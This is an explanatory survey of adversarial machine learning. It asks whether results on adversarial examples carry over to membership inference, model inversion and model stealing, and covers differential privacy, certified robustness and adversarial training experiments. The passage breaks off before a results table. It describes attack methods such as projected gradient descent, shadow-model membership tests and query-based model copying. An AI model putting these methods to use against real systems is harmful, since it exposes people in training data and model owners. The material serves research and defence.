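# Do findings about adversarial examples carry over to membership inference, data reconstruction and model stealing?

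## The attacks, and four things that could carry over between them

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. An attacker may alter an input so that a model gets it wrong, work out which records the model was trained on, reconstruct some of the training data, or copy the model by sending it queries. Altered inputs, known as adversarial examples, have long had a reputation as the most studied of these attacks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits their discovery with significant growth in the field over the past decade. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, note that general surveys of the field concentrate on altered inputs and corrupted training data and usually mention model copying only briefly.

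If findings about adversarial examples also held for the other attacks, researchers could avoid a lot of repeated work. Few have checked whether they do. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) reports that existing studies largely treat the threats in isolation. Whether the findings hold depends on the kind of finding and on how researchers judge an attack's success.

### A classifier and what an attacker can see of it

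Much of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. The usual small dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. For each image, a neural network computes ten raw scores, and the softmax function converts them into ten positive numbers that add up to one, called confidence scores. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space, which the classifier divides into regions, one for each label. The borders between the regions are its decision boundary.

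The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which a training program sets by working through labelled examples called the training data. The program adjusts them to lower the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct class. Confidence of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and confidence of 10% gives 2.3. Developers set aside other labelled images as test data. A model that does much better on its training images than on its test images has overfitted.

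Attackers differ in how much of this they know. With white-box access, they know the whole system, including its parameters. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may be all the confidence scores or just the predicted label. Grey-box access covers everything in between.

### The attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks with the same goal.

| Family | What the attacker wants | What the attacker typically needs | Who bears the harm |
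|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong answer on a chosen input | Control of the input, plus the parameters, the model's answers or a similar model | Whoever relies on the answer |
| Poisoning | A less accurate model, or one with a planted weakness | Control of part of the training data or of the model | The model's owner and users |
| Membership inference | To know whether a given record was in the training data | The record, the model's answers and often similar data | The person whom the record describes |
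| Model inversion | A recognisable likeness of training data | The parameters or the answers, and often public images of the same kind | The people in the training data |
| Model stealing | A working copy of the model | Answers to many queries | The model's owner |

Evasion is the use of adversarial examples. Write $f_\theta$ for a classifier with parameters $\theta$, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $\ell$ for the loss. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible while staying within a bound $\epsilon$:

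$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

A common bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that no colour value of any pixel changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who has the parameters can compute which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. In projected gradient descent, the attacker takes a small step in that direction, brings the image back within the bound if needed, and repeats. Attackers without the parameters can estimate the direction from the model's outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

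The best-known defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack just described. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. At each step the training program attacks the current model, then adjusts the parameters so that the model handles the altered images better. The inner problem has many separate local maxima, so it was not obvious that this would work. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together, so one good run is a reasonable approximation of the worst case. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes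 an average over all the images that the model might be given. A real training program can only average over its training set, and this difference matters for privacy.

Poisoning happens before or during training. The attacker plants bad records in the training data, or tampers with the model directly, to lower its accuracy or to make it misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger gives the attacker either a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source, and the attacker has to tell which it is. A correct answer can itself do harm, for instance when the training data come from a study of patients with a rare disease. The simplest attack guesses "member"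 whenever the model's loss on the record is below some threshold, because training lowers the loss on members. The paper's own attack, LiRA, accounts for some records being easier than others. The attacker trains many imitation models, called shadow models, some with the record and some without it, then checks which group the target model's score on that record fits better.

What such an attacker exploits is memorisation, the degree to which a model's behaviour on a record depends on that record having been in the training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) introduced the idea in this form, and Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, write it as a difference between two probabilities:

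$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr\big[f_{S}(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr\big[f_{S \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

Here $f_S$ is a model trained on the whole set $S$, and $f_{S \setminus i}$ is one trained on $S$ without record $i$. A value near one means that the model gets record $i$ right only because it was trained on it. Outliers and mislabelled images tend to score high. Memorisation is measured for each record, whereas overfitting is an average over all of them.

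Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record. A training procedure is differentially private if no outcome is much more probable with one training set than with another that differs in a single record. The parameter epsilon caps the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta is a small allowance for exceptions. (This epsilon is unrelated to the bound on changes to an image.) In practice, the training program clips each record's contribution to every update and adds random noise. The guarantee limits membership inference directly, but its strength depends on epsilon. Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, consider the guarantee meaningful for values up to 1, which allows a ratio of about 2.7. The 2020 US census release used 19.61, which allows a ratio above 300 million.

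In model inversion, the attacker starts from a label, such as one person in a face-recognition model, and searches for an image that the model assigns to that label with high confidence. Recent attacks search among the outputs of an image generator trained on public pictures, so the result at least looks like a face. The attacker gets a likeness of the class. Recovering a particular training photograph is a harder form of data reconstruction, and one such attack that NIST describes assumes the attacker already knows every other training record.

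An attacker can steal a model using only queries, by sending inputs to the target, collecting the outputs and training a surrogate model on the pairs. Developers use a similar process, called distillation, to train a small network to reproduce the outputs of their own large one. For language models, the term now also covers the attack. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish theft, where the attacker wants to avoid the expense of building the model, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a copy with visible parameters to prepare another attack, such as evasion or membership inference.

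### How researchers measure success

Researchers measure resistance to evasion by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within the bound. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models under the 8/255 bound and reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust model reached 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%, so it misclassified about a quarter of the images under attack. All such figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them.

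Membership inference long had a similar measure, the share of right guesses when half the records are members. Carlini and colleagues showed why this average misleads. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time on anybody, but only the first can expose anyone. The simple loss attack showed the same problem on a CIFAR-10 classifier. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses of membership should have been most reliable.

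They therefore proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack flags when it may wrongly flag only, say, one non-member in a thousand. At that false-positive rate, the loss attack flagged no members.

This measure is much better, but it still makes attacks look more effective than they are when members are rare. Suppose an attack flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If half of the candidates are members, about 91% of the records it flags are members. If one in ten is a member, about 53% are. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recalculated published results with one member in ten, and only 16 of 61 pairs of attack and dataset kept a precision of 95% or more. Jebreel and colleagues also found that the set of records LiRA flags at very low false-positive rates changes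 considerably from one training run to the next. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a false-positive rate computed across all records need not be the rate for any one person's record. A good score on this measure is therefore stronger evidence that a model leaks than that an attacker could credibly identify a particular member.

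A stolen copy can be scored on accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right, or on fidelity (also called agreement), the share on which it gives the same answer as the original. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the two conflict whenever the original makes mistakes. If the original is right on 95% of inputs, a perfectly faithful copy repeats its errors on the other 5%, while a copy that is always right disagrees with it there. A thief cares about accuracy, but an attacker using the copy for reconnaissance needs fidelity. High fidelity is hard to reach. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copy agreed with the original at most 93.4% of the time, although the attacker had all the training data and the training settings. A functionally equivalent copy meets a stricter standard, agreeing with the original on every possible input. An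 attacker who sees only answers can't be sure of recovering identical parameters, because doubling the weights going into a neuron of a common type and halving those coming out leaves every answer unchanged.

For model inversion, *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) names two common measures. Reconstruction error is the pixel-by-pixel difference from the original image. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a second classifier, trained on the same private data as the target, recognises as the right person.

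Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that this second classifier counts far too many reconstructions as successes. They used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose multimodal model, to judge whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. For one attack on a face-recognition model, the success rate was 91.39% by the usual measure and 28.37% by theirs. The corrected rate stayed below 80% in all 27 set-ups, including some where reported success had exceeded 90%. Gemini makes mistakes too, but it matched real photographs of different people only 4.41% of the time, too rarely to explain such a large gap between the two measures.

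### Four meanings of "carry over"

The phrase can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

A defence against one attack may increase or reduce a model's exposure to another. Duddu and colleagues call such side effects unintended interactions. Researchers most readily cite adversarial training, which raises membership leakage in many experiments. A defence may also have no guaranteed effect on another attack. For example, differential privacy, as NIST notes, does not guarantee protection against model stealing, because it protects the training data rather than the model itself.

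An explanation may hold for more than one attack. One account of adversarial examples is that classifiers rely on non-robust features. These patterns predict the label on new images, but people cannot see them and small changes easily disturb them. If this reliance also made models easier to steal or invert, the account would carry over. Ho and colleagues offer a narrower case. The false successes they found in model inversion meet the formal definition of a less familiar kind of adversarial example, an image that the model still gives the old label when people no longer would. They also behave like adversarial examples. In one set-up, the second classifier accepted 89.04% of the failed reconstructions, compared with 0.94% of ordinary photographs of strangers.

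A technique from one attack may be useful in another. For example, *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* uses adversarial examples to improve model inversion, and an attacker who has stolen a copy of a model can use it to prepare adversarial examples. Techniques can be reused in this way even if the two attacks don't have a common cause.

Lastly, the main lesson from adversarial examples, that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, may carry over to the other attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified and with knowledge of how it works. Such tests are easy to run badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive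 attacks, and no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Privacy defences could need the same testing even if they had nothing else in common with defences against evasion. Carlini and colleagues report that many privacy defences without a formal proof have been broken by more advanced attacks.

Two CIFAR-10 classifiers illustrate how these meanings differ. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one. The ordinary model classified 100% of its training images and 95% of its test images correctly. The adversarially trained model classified 99% and 87% correctly, and its losses on members and non-members were visibly further apart. The defence therefore increased exposure to another attack, membership inference.

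The simplest shared explanation, that sensitivity to small changes in the input causes both weaknesses, fits the same pair poorly. If it were right, training that reduces this sensitivity should have reduced both, but the model became less vulnerable to adversarial examples and leaked more about membership. Song and colleagues suggest that the leak grew because adversarial training holds predictions steady around each training image, which gives each image more influence on the model. One technique did carry over, since they inferred membership more accurately when they also used the model's predictions on adversarially altered records. The lesson about averages applies to their study too, because it scored attacks by the share of correct guesses, which doesn't show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence.

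### Transfer between models, and robustness to corrupted data

Carrying over, in the four meanings above, concerns two attack families, often on a single model. This differs from "transfer" in the literature on evasion, which usually means that an adversarial example made on one model also fools another, and so involves one attack family and two models. An attacker without access to the target's parameters can use transfer by altering an image until it fools a surrogate and then sending it to the target.

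"Robustness" is the more confusing word, because in statistics it often refers to corrupted training data. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) describes an adversary who may look at the whole dataset and then change a fixed fraction of the samples in any way; a robust algorithm still gives accurate results. This tampering happens before the algorithm runs, whereas an adversarial example reaches a model that has finished training. Some papers nonetheless call resistance to corrupted samples "adversarial robustness". *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) turns any "adversarially robust" algorithm into a differentially private one, and *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in the same sense. Someone who knew only that last title might expect an adversarially trained image classifier to keep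 its training data private. The CIFAR-10 pair behaves in the opposite way, which doesn't contradict the paper because the two results concern different kinds of robustness.

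## What theory says about robustness and privacy

Proofs link privacy to robustness against both altered inputs and corrupted training data. Most start from the definition of differential privacy, which also limits how well anyone can infer membership. The theory of adversarial training is separate and rests on stronger assumptions.

### The limit on any membership test

In symbols, a randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

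$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

An outcome here is a trained model. Suppose that $D$ contains Alice's record and $D'$ does not. An attacker who sees the model answers "member" for some models and "non-member" for the others. Take $S$ to be the set of models that lead to the answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

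$$\text{true-positive rate} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, give the bound in this form. The definition covers every set $S$, so the bound holds for every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power who knows all the other records. Exchanging the two training sets and considering the answer "non-member" gives a second inequality, with each rate replaced by one minus the other. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that the two inequalities together are equivalent to the definition, so differential privacy is exactly a limit on membership tests.

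With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible delta, no attack can flag more than 0.27% of members when epsilon is 1, because $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.72. When epsilon is 8, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981 and the bound is 298%, so it has no effect. The second inequality still applies, but the limit it sets is 99.97% of members.

*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives a matching limit on how sure an attacker can be that a record was in the training data. Seeing the model can multiply the odds of membership by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the limit also depends on how common members are among the candidate records. The table applies both limits with $\delta = 0$.

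| Epsilon | Highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Highest probability of membership if half the candidates are members | The same if one in ten is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% | 86% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.7% |

Other summaries of the guarantee can hide this. Yeom and colleagues, in *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, bound the attacker's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) by $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, which is uninformative once epsilon passes 0.69. Erlingsson and colleagues tightened the bound to $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ when delta is zero, which is 63% for an epsilon of 1. A cap on the advantage alone is weak protection at low false-positive rates. In an example from *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference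 for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026), a cap of 10 percentage points would let an attack flag 10.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A finer analysis of the same training method lowers the 10.1% to 0.92%.

A large epsilon does not show that a model leaks, because epsilon is only an upper limit on leakage and its size depends on how the developer calculates it. Erlingsson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on shopping records with different amounts of noise. For one noise level, three ways of calculating epsilon gave 8,421, 37,722 and 10. An attack based on the loss flagged 7.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, only slightly better than chance. That attack was simple, and a stronger one might have identified more members.

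When epsilon is large, then, the evidence for privacy has to come from testing. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) criticizes the use of values above 50 in some applications, and says that developers of most such implementations call the data protected without measuring the privacy achieved. Privacy auditing is one way to measure it. The auditor estimates how often certain outcomes occur with and without a chosen record, and uses the difference to calculate a lower limit on epsilon (*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, 2025).

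### Pixels in place of records

The "records" in the definition of differential privacy need not be people's data. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treated a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. Differential privacy then means that a small change to the image can only slightly change the probabilities of the classifier's outputs, which is close to what a defence against adversarial examples needs.

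Their method, PixelDP, adds random noise to the image or to an early layer of the network. The scores for each label then vary from run to run, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest average score. Write $A_k(x)$ for the random score of label $k$ on image $x$. If the scores are differentially private with respect to any change $\alpha$ up to a chosen size $L$, their averages obey the same inequality as the probabilities:

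$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A_k(x+\alpha)] + \delta$$

Now let $p$ be the average score of the leading label and $q$ that of the runner-up. An attacker can push the leader down to $(p-\delta)/e^{\varepsilon}$ at worst, and can raise a rival to $e^{\varepsilon}q + \delta$ at most. The prediction cannot change if the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to

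$$p \;>\; e^{2\varepsilon} q + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

Lecuyer and colleagues used an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.05 in their experiments. Suppose the leading label has an average score of 0.90 and the runner-up has 0.05. The right-hand side is 7.39 × 0.05 + 3.72 × 0.05, or about 0.56. Since 0.90 is larger, no change of size $L$ or less can alter the prediction. With scores of 0.80 and 0.10, the right-hand side is 0.92 and the test fails. The method then cannot rule out an adversarial example, though one may not exist.

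The second image may still pass for smaller changes. With the amount of noise fixed, epsilon is proportional to the size of the change, so halving $L$ halves epsilon to 0.5. The threshold then falls to 0.40, so a score of 0.80 passes.

The guarantee requires a lot of noise. For noise drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the standard deviation must be

$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\frac{\Delta L}{\varepsilon}$$

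where $\Delta$ is the most by which the layers before the noise can magnify a change. If the noise goes straight onto the image, $\Delta$ is 1. With $L$ at 0.1 and the same epsilon and delta, the standard deviation is about 0.25, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The network also has to run repeatedly to estimate the average scores. Certifying a prediction typically took 300 runs and 42 times as long as a single run. Because these averages are estimates, each certificate has a small probability of error, which more runs can reduce.

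A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it gets right and can certify. Unlike the robust accuracies from AutoAttack, it is a lower limit that no future attack within the stated size can reduce. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, one PixelDP classifier had a certified accuracy of 59% for changes smaller than 0.09. Its clean accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 77.5% for the undefended network.

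Those certified changes are small. Lecuyer and colleagues measured them by the 2-norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by the usual 8/255 gives a 2-norm of 1.74. That is about 19 times the size certified on ImageNet, even though ImageNet images are much larger. For attacks that limit the change to each colour value, as the 8/255 limit does, the method's guarantees were weaker than those of earlier certified defences.

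PixelDP's robustness guarantee is formally differential privacy, but it gives no privacy to the training data. The two "databases" in the guarantee are two versions of an image that the finished model is classifying. Membership inference concerns two training sets, and PixelDP does not limit how much the model's parameters depend on any one training record. A model could store every training photograph in its parameters and still pass PixelDP's robustness test for most of its predictions. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training procedure does not protect the training data, and that private training does not necessarily produce models with PixelDP's guarantee. A developer who wants both guarantees has to provide each one separately, as *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) does with a separate epsilon and delta for the pixels.

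### Private estimation and corrupted training data

Robustness and privacy are most closely connected in statistical estimation, such as estimating a population's average from a sample. Here, robustness means that the estimation procedure, called an estimator, withstands corrupted training records, not altered inputs.

Privacy implies some robustness, and this direction is easy to prove. If changing one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, changing $k$ records can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose a private estimator with $\varepsilon = 1$ gives a bad answer once in a million runs on clean data. If an adversary corrupts ten records, the chance of a bad answer rises by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which brings it to no more than 2.2%. So the estimator is also robust, but only to a handful of corrupted records. To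 withstand corruption of 1% of a large dataset, it would need an extremely small chance of failure on clean data.

Getting privacy from robustness is harder, because a robust estimator need not be private. For example, the median of 101 salaries is robust, since an adversary who changes ten of them can move it by at most ten places in the ranking. But it isn't private, because it is one employee's exact salary. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two general reasons for the difference. Privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, while robustness only has to hold for data from a reasonable source. Privacy also has to hide ordinary records, whereas robustness has to limit the effect of outliers.

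Hopkins and colleagues and Asi and colleagues independently found the same way of turning a robust estimator into a private one. In the version of Asi and colleagues, the procedure gives each possible answer $t$ a score, $\text{len}(t)$, which is the smallest number of records that someone would have to change for the robust estimator to return $t$. It then picks an answer at random, with probabilities

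$$\Pr[t] \;\propto\; e^{-\varepsilon\,\text{len}(t)/2}$$

In the salary example with an epsilon of 1, the true median has a score of zero. A salary 20 places higher has a score of 20, because someone would have to move 20 low salaries to the top to make it the median. That salary is therefore about 22,000 times less likely to be published than the true median.

The result is private because changing one person's record changes every score by at most one. Each weight then changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, and so does the total that the weights are divided by, so each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The result is accurate because the original estimator is robust. If changing a few records can't move that estimator far from the truth, every answer far from the truth has a high score and therefore a tiny probability.

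However, the number of such answers grows exponentially with the number $d$ of quantities to estimate, and their combined probability matters, so the robust estimator has to tolerate roughly $d/\varepsilon$ corrupted records, times a logarithmic factor. For a single quantity, Asi and colleagues proved that the best possible errors of private and robust estimation are the same up to a constant factor, under mild conditions and when $\varepsilon$ is suitably matched to the fraction of corrupted records. With more quantities, their two bounds can differ by a factor of about $d$.

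Hopkins and colleagues calculated how much data the conversion needs. To estimate the centre of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian distribution to within $\alpha$, knowing only that it lies within a distance $R$ of the origin, the number of samples is, up to constants,

$$n \approx \frac{d}{\alpha^2} + \frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon} + \frac{d \log R}{\varepsilon}$$

The first term is the requirement without privacy. With 100 dimensions, an error of 0.1, an epsilon of 1 and an $R$ of 1,000, the terms are 10,000, 1,000 and about 700, so privacy adds less than a fifth to the requirement.

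The general conversion preserves accuracy but may take an impractical amount of computing time. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some problems, including the Gaussian one. They also give a case in which the general conversion uses more data than necessary, so the equivalence is not exact for every problem.

The conversion from robustness to privacy requires a model that resists changes to its training records, which an adversarially trained image classifier may not do. The easy direction, from privacy to robustness, does apply to classifiers because it uses only the definition of differential privacy. Private training therefore gives some protection against poisoning. At an epsilon of 8 the protection is negligible, since two poisoned records could raise the chance of a bad model by a factor of nearly nine million.

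### Why adversarial training could increase leakage

The main theoretical argument about adversarial training is that making a model more robust makes it less private. Yeom and colleagues start with a very simple attack on an ordinary classifier. The attack predicts that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. Its true-positive rate is the model's accuracy on training data and its false-positive rate is the model's accuracy on new data, so its advantage (the first rate minus the second) is the gap between the two accuracies. This gap is 5 percentage points for Song and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 12 for their adversarially trained one.

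They then change the test so that the attacker searches for an alteration within the allowed bound that makes the model misclassify the record, and guesses "member" if the search finds none. If the search always finds such an alteration when one exists, the attacker's advantage equals the model's robust accuracy on training data minus its robust accuracy on new data. Adversarial training aims to make the model robust around its training records. Whenever the model is less robust around new records, the attacker can use the difference to infer which records were in the training data.

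The proof assumes a perfect search, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that no such attack exists in practice. It also covers only the average advantage, and it doesn't show that adversarial training must increase leakage. That depends on whether the gap is larger for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy, which only experiments can show.

The same theorem, combined with the limit on membership tests, gives a modest result in favour of private training. The gap in robust accuracy is the advantage of a membership attack, and differential privacy with delta at zero limits every such advantage to $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$. This limit covers attackers with unlimited computing power, so it applies even to an attack that uses the perfect search. A model trained with an epsilon of 0.1 can therefore be, on average, at most 9.5 percentage points more robust on its training images than on new ones,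 though it may still be equally fragile on both.

Hayes (2020) proved in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* that adversarial training can either raise or lower the risk of membership inference. The proof concerns a simple artificial task with two classes. Each feature of an input varies around $\mu$ in one class and around $-\mu$ in the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier gives each feature a positive or negative weight of limited size. Hayes measured leakage by the loss gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the $n$ training records.

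Ordinary training sets the sign of each weight by the feature's average over the training set, after reversing the sign of the inputs from the second class. This average should be near $\mu$. A training record affects the model when it helps to push the average across zero, which becomes very unlikely as the training set grows. Adversarial training lets an attacker shift every feature by up to $\rho$, so in effect the average has to exceed $\rho$ instead of zero. If $\rho$ is smaller than $\mu$, the average is now closer to the point at which the weight changes, and individual records matter more. The two loss gaps shrink roughly in proportion to

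$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,e^{-n\mu^2/2\sigma^2} \quad \text{(ordinary)} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,e^{-n(\mu-\rho)^2/2\sigma^2} \quad \text{(adversarial)}$$

Set $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to 1, $\rho$ to 0.5 and $n$ to 20. The exponential factor is about 0.00005 for ordinary training and 0.08 for adversarial training. More data reduces the leakage in both cases, but much more slowly with adversarial training. For $\rho$ below $\mu$, Hayes proved that the adversarially trained model has the larger loss gap whenever

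$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu\rho}\,\log\frac{\mu+\rho}{\mu-\rho}$$

In this example the threshold is 1.1, so two training records are enough to exceed it. The threshold is higher when the classes overlap more, and below it adversarial training can reduce the gap. Hayes reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. With 200 to 500 training images, adversarially trained models leaked less than ordinary ones, but leakage from ordinary models fell faster as the training set grew.

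The other favourable case is less useful. When $\rho$ equals $2\mu$, adversarial training gives a smaller loss gap for every size of training set. But a shift of $2\mu$ moves a typical input of one class onto a typical input of the other, so no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Hayes accepts that such inputs are hardly adversarial examples in the usual sense. The formula for the adversarially trained weights also mistakenly reverses the sign of a weight when $\rho$ exceeds the feature's average, although a weight of zero would give a lower worst-case loss. Correcting this halves the difference between the two loss gaps but does not change which is larger.

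A more serious problem is that the loss gap may not measure leakage well. To connect the two, Hayes assumes that one loss threshold suits every record and that no single record has much influence on the model. To support the first assumption, the paper cites a finding that individual thresholds raised the accuracy of membership inference on CIFAR-10 by only 0.5%. That figure is an average over all records, so it is weak evidence about the few that are most exposed.

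A model with a small loss gap can also leak severely. Yeom and colleagues prove this with a malicious training program. For every training record, the program adds a scrambled version with a label that depends on a secret key. An attacker who has the key submits the scrambled version of a record and checks whether the model returns the expected label. The model behaves almost normally on real data and overfits very little, yet the attacker can recognise members almost perfectly. Overfitting is enough to cause leakage but is not necessary for it, so low overfitting does not prove that a model is private, whether or not it was adversarially trained.

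### Model stealing

The theory of model stealing asks a different question, namely how many queries it takes to recover a function. For some models the answer is simple algebra. A logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, computes its confidence $p$ from the input $x$, a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

An attacker who queries a binary logistic regression model with a chosen input $x$ and sees the exact confidence gets one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. With $d$ features there are $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ suitably chosen queries recover the whole model. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, that is 3,073 queries. But Jagielski and colleagues proved that for some small neural networks, the number of queries needed for an exact copy grows exponentially with the network's width.

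Adversarial training doesn't change the number of queries needed to steal a linear model, because it changes the values of the weights but not how many there are. This is weak evidence about real attacks on neural networks, where the attacker wants an approximate copy and the shape of the decision boundary may matter. A robust network's answers change less abruptly around typical inputs, which might make it easier to imitate, but this is a conjecture that the theorems on certified robustness don't cover.

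Nor does differential privacy prevent copying, since its guarantee for the training data holds even if the developer publishes all the parameters.

### Which transfers have proofs

Private algorithms provably tolerate a few corrupted training records, and a suitable estimator that is robust to such corruption can provably be made private by adding randomness in the right way. Protection therefore carries over in both directions, although the second result applies to statistical estimation and not to neural networks in general.

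The proofs establish much less about robustness to altered inputs. The mathematics of differential privacy can certify that a classifier's predictions are robust to such alterations, but this doesn't protect the training data. If a model is more robust on training records than on new ones, an attacker can use the difference to infer membership. Private training limits that difference without making the model robust. None of these theorems shows that adversarial training protects training data or that it must expose it. Hayes could calculate the effect of adversarial training on privacy only in one simple model, where its direction depended on the size of the alterations and the amount of training data.

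## Experiments on adversarial training and membership inference

Theory does not settle whether adversarial training exposes training data, so only experiments can answer the question. Most later work builds on the experiments of Song and colleagues. They compared a defended model with an undefended one in sixteen cases, including a pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers, and leakage rose in thirteen.

### Six defences and three ways to attack them

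Three of the defences train the model on altered inputs. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues sets a strict bound on the size of each change. Distributional adversarial training replaces this bound with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. TRADES trains on the unaltered images and adds a penalty when the model's answers on an image and its altered version differ.

The other three defences are verifiable. The training program calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the loss anywhere within the bound, instead of running an attack, and adjusts the parameters to lower that limit. In interval bound propagation, for example, the program uses the range of values that each pixel could take to work out, layer by layer, the range that each neuron could take. The calculated limit is usually higher than the true worst case, so the model is trained against more than any attacker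 could do.

Song and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, Yale Face (2,414 greyscale photographs of 38 people under varied lighting) and Fashion-MNIST (60,000 small greyscale training images of clothing). The verifiable defences did not scale to the large network used for CIFAR-10, so Song and colleagues report results for them only on Yale Face and Fashion-MNIST.

All the main attacks guess "member" if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. The simplest uses the confidence on the unaltered record. A second alters the record by projected gradient descent and uses the confidence on the altered version. A third applies to models with verifiable defences and uses the lowest confidence guaranteed for any alteration within the allowed bound. Song and colleagues chose the threshold for each attack that gave the most correct guesses. A real attacker would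 have to estimate it from shadow models and would probably do slightly worse.

The table gives results for selected models. The last column is the attacker's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) for the most successful attack.

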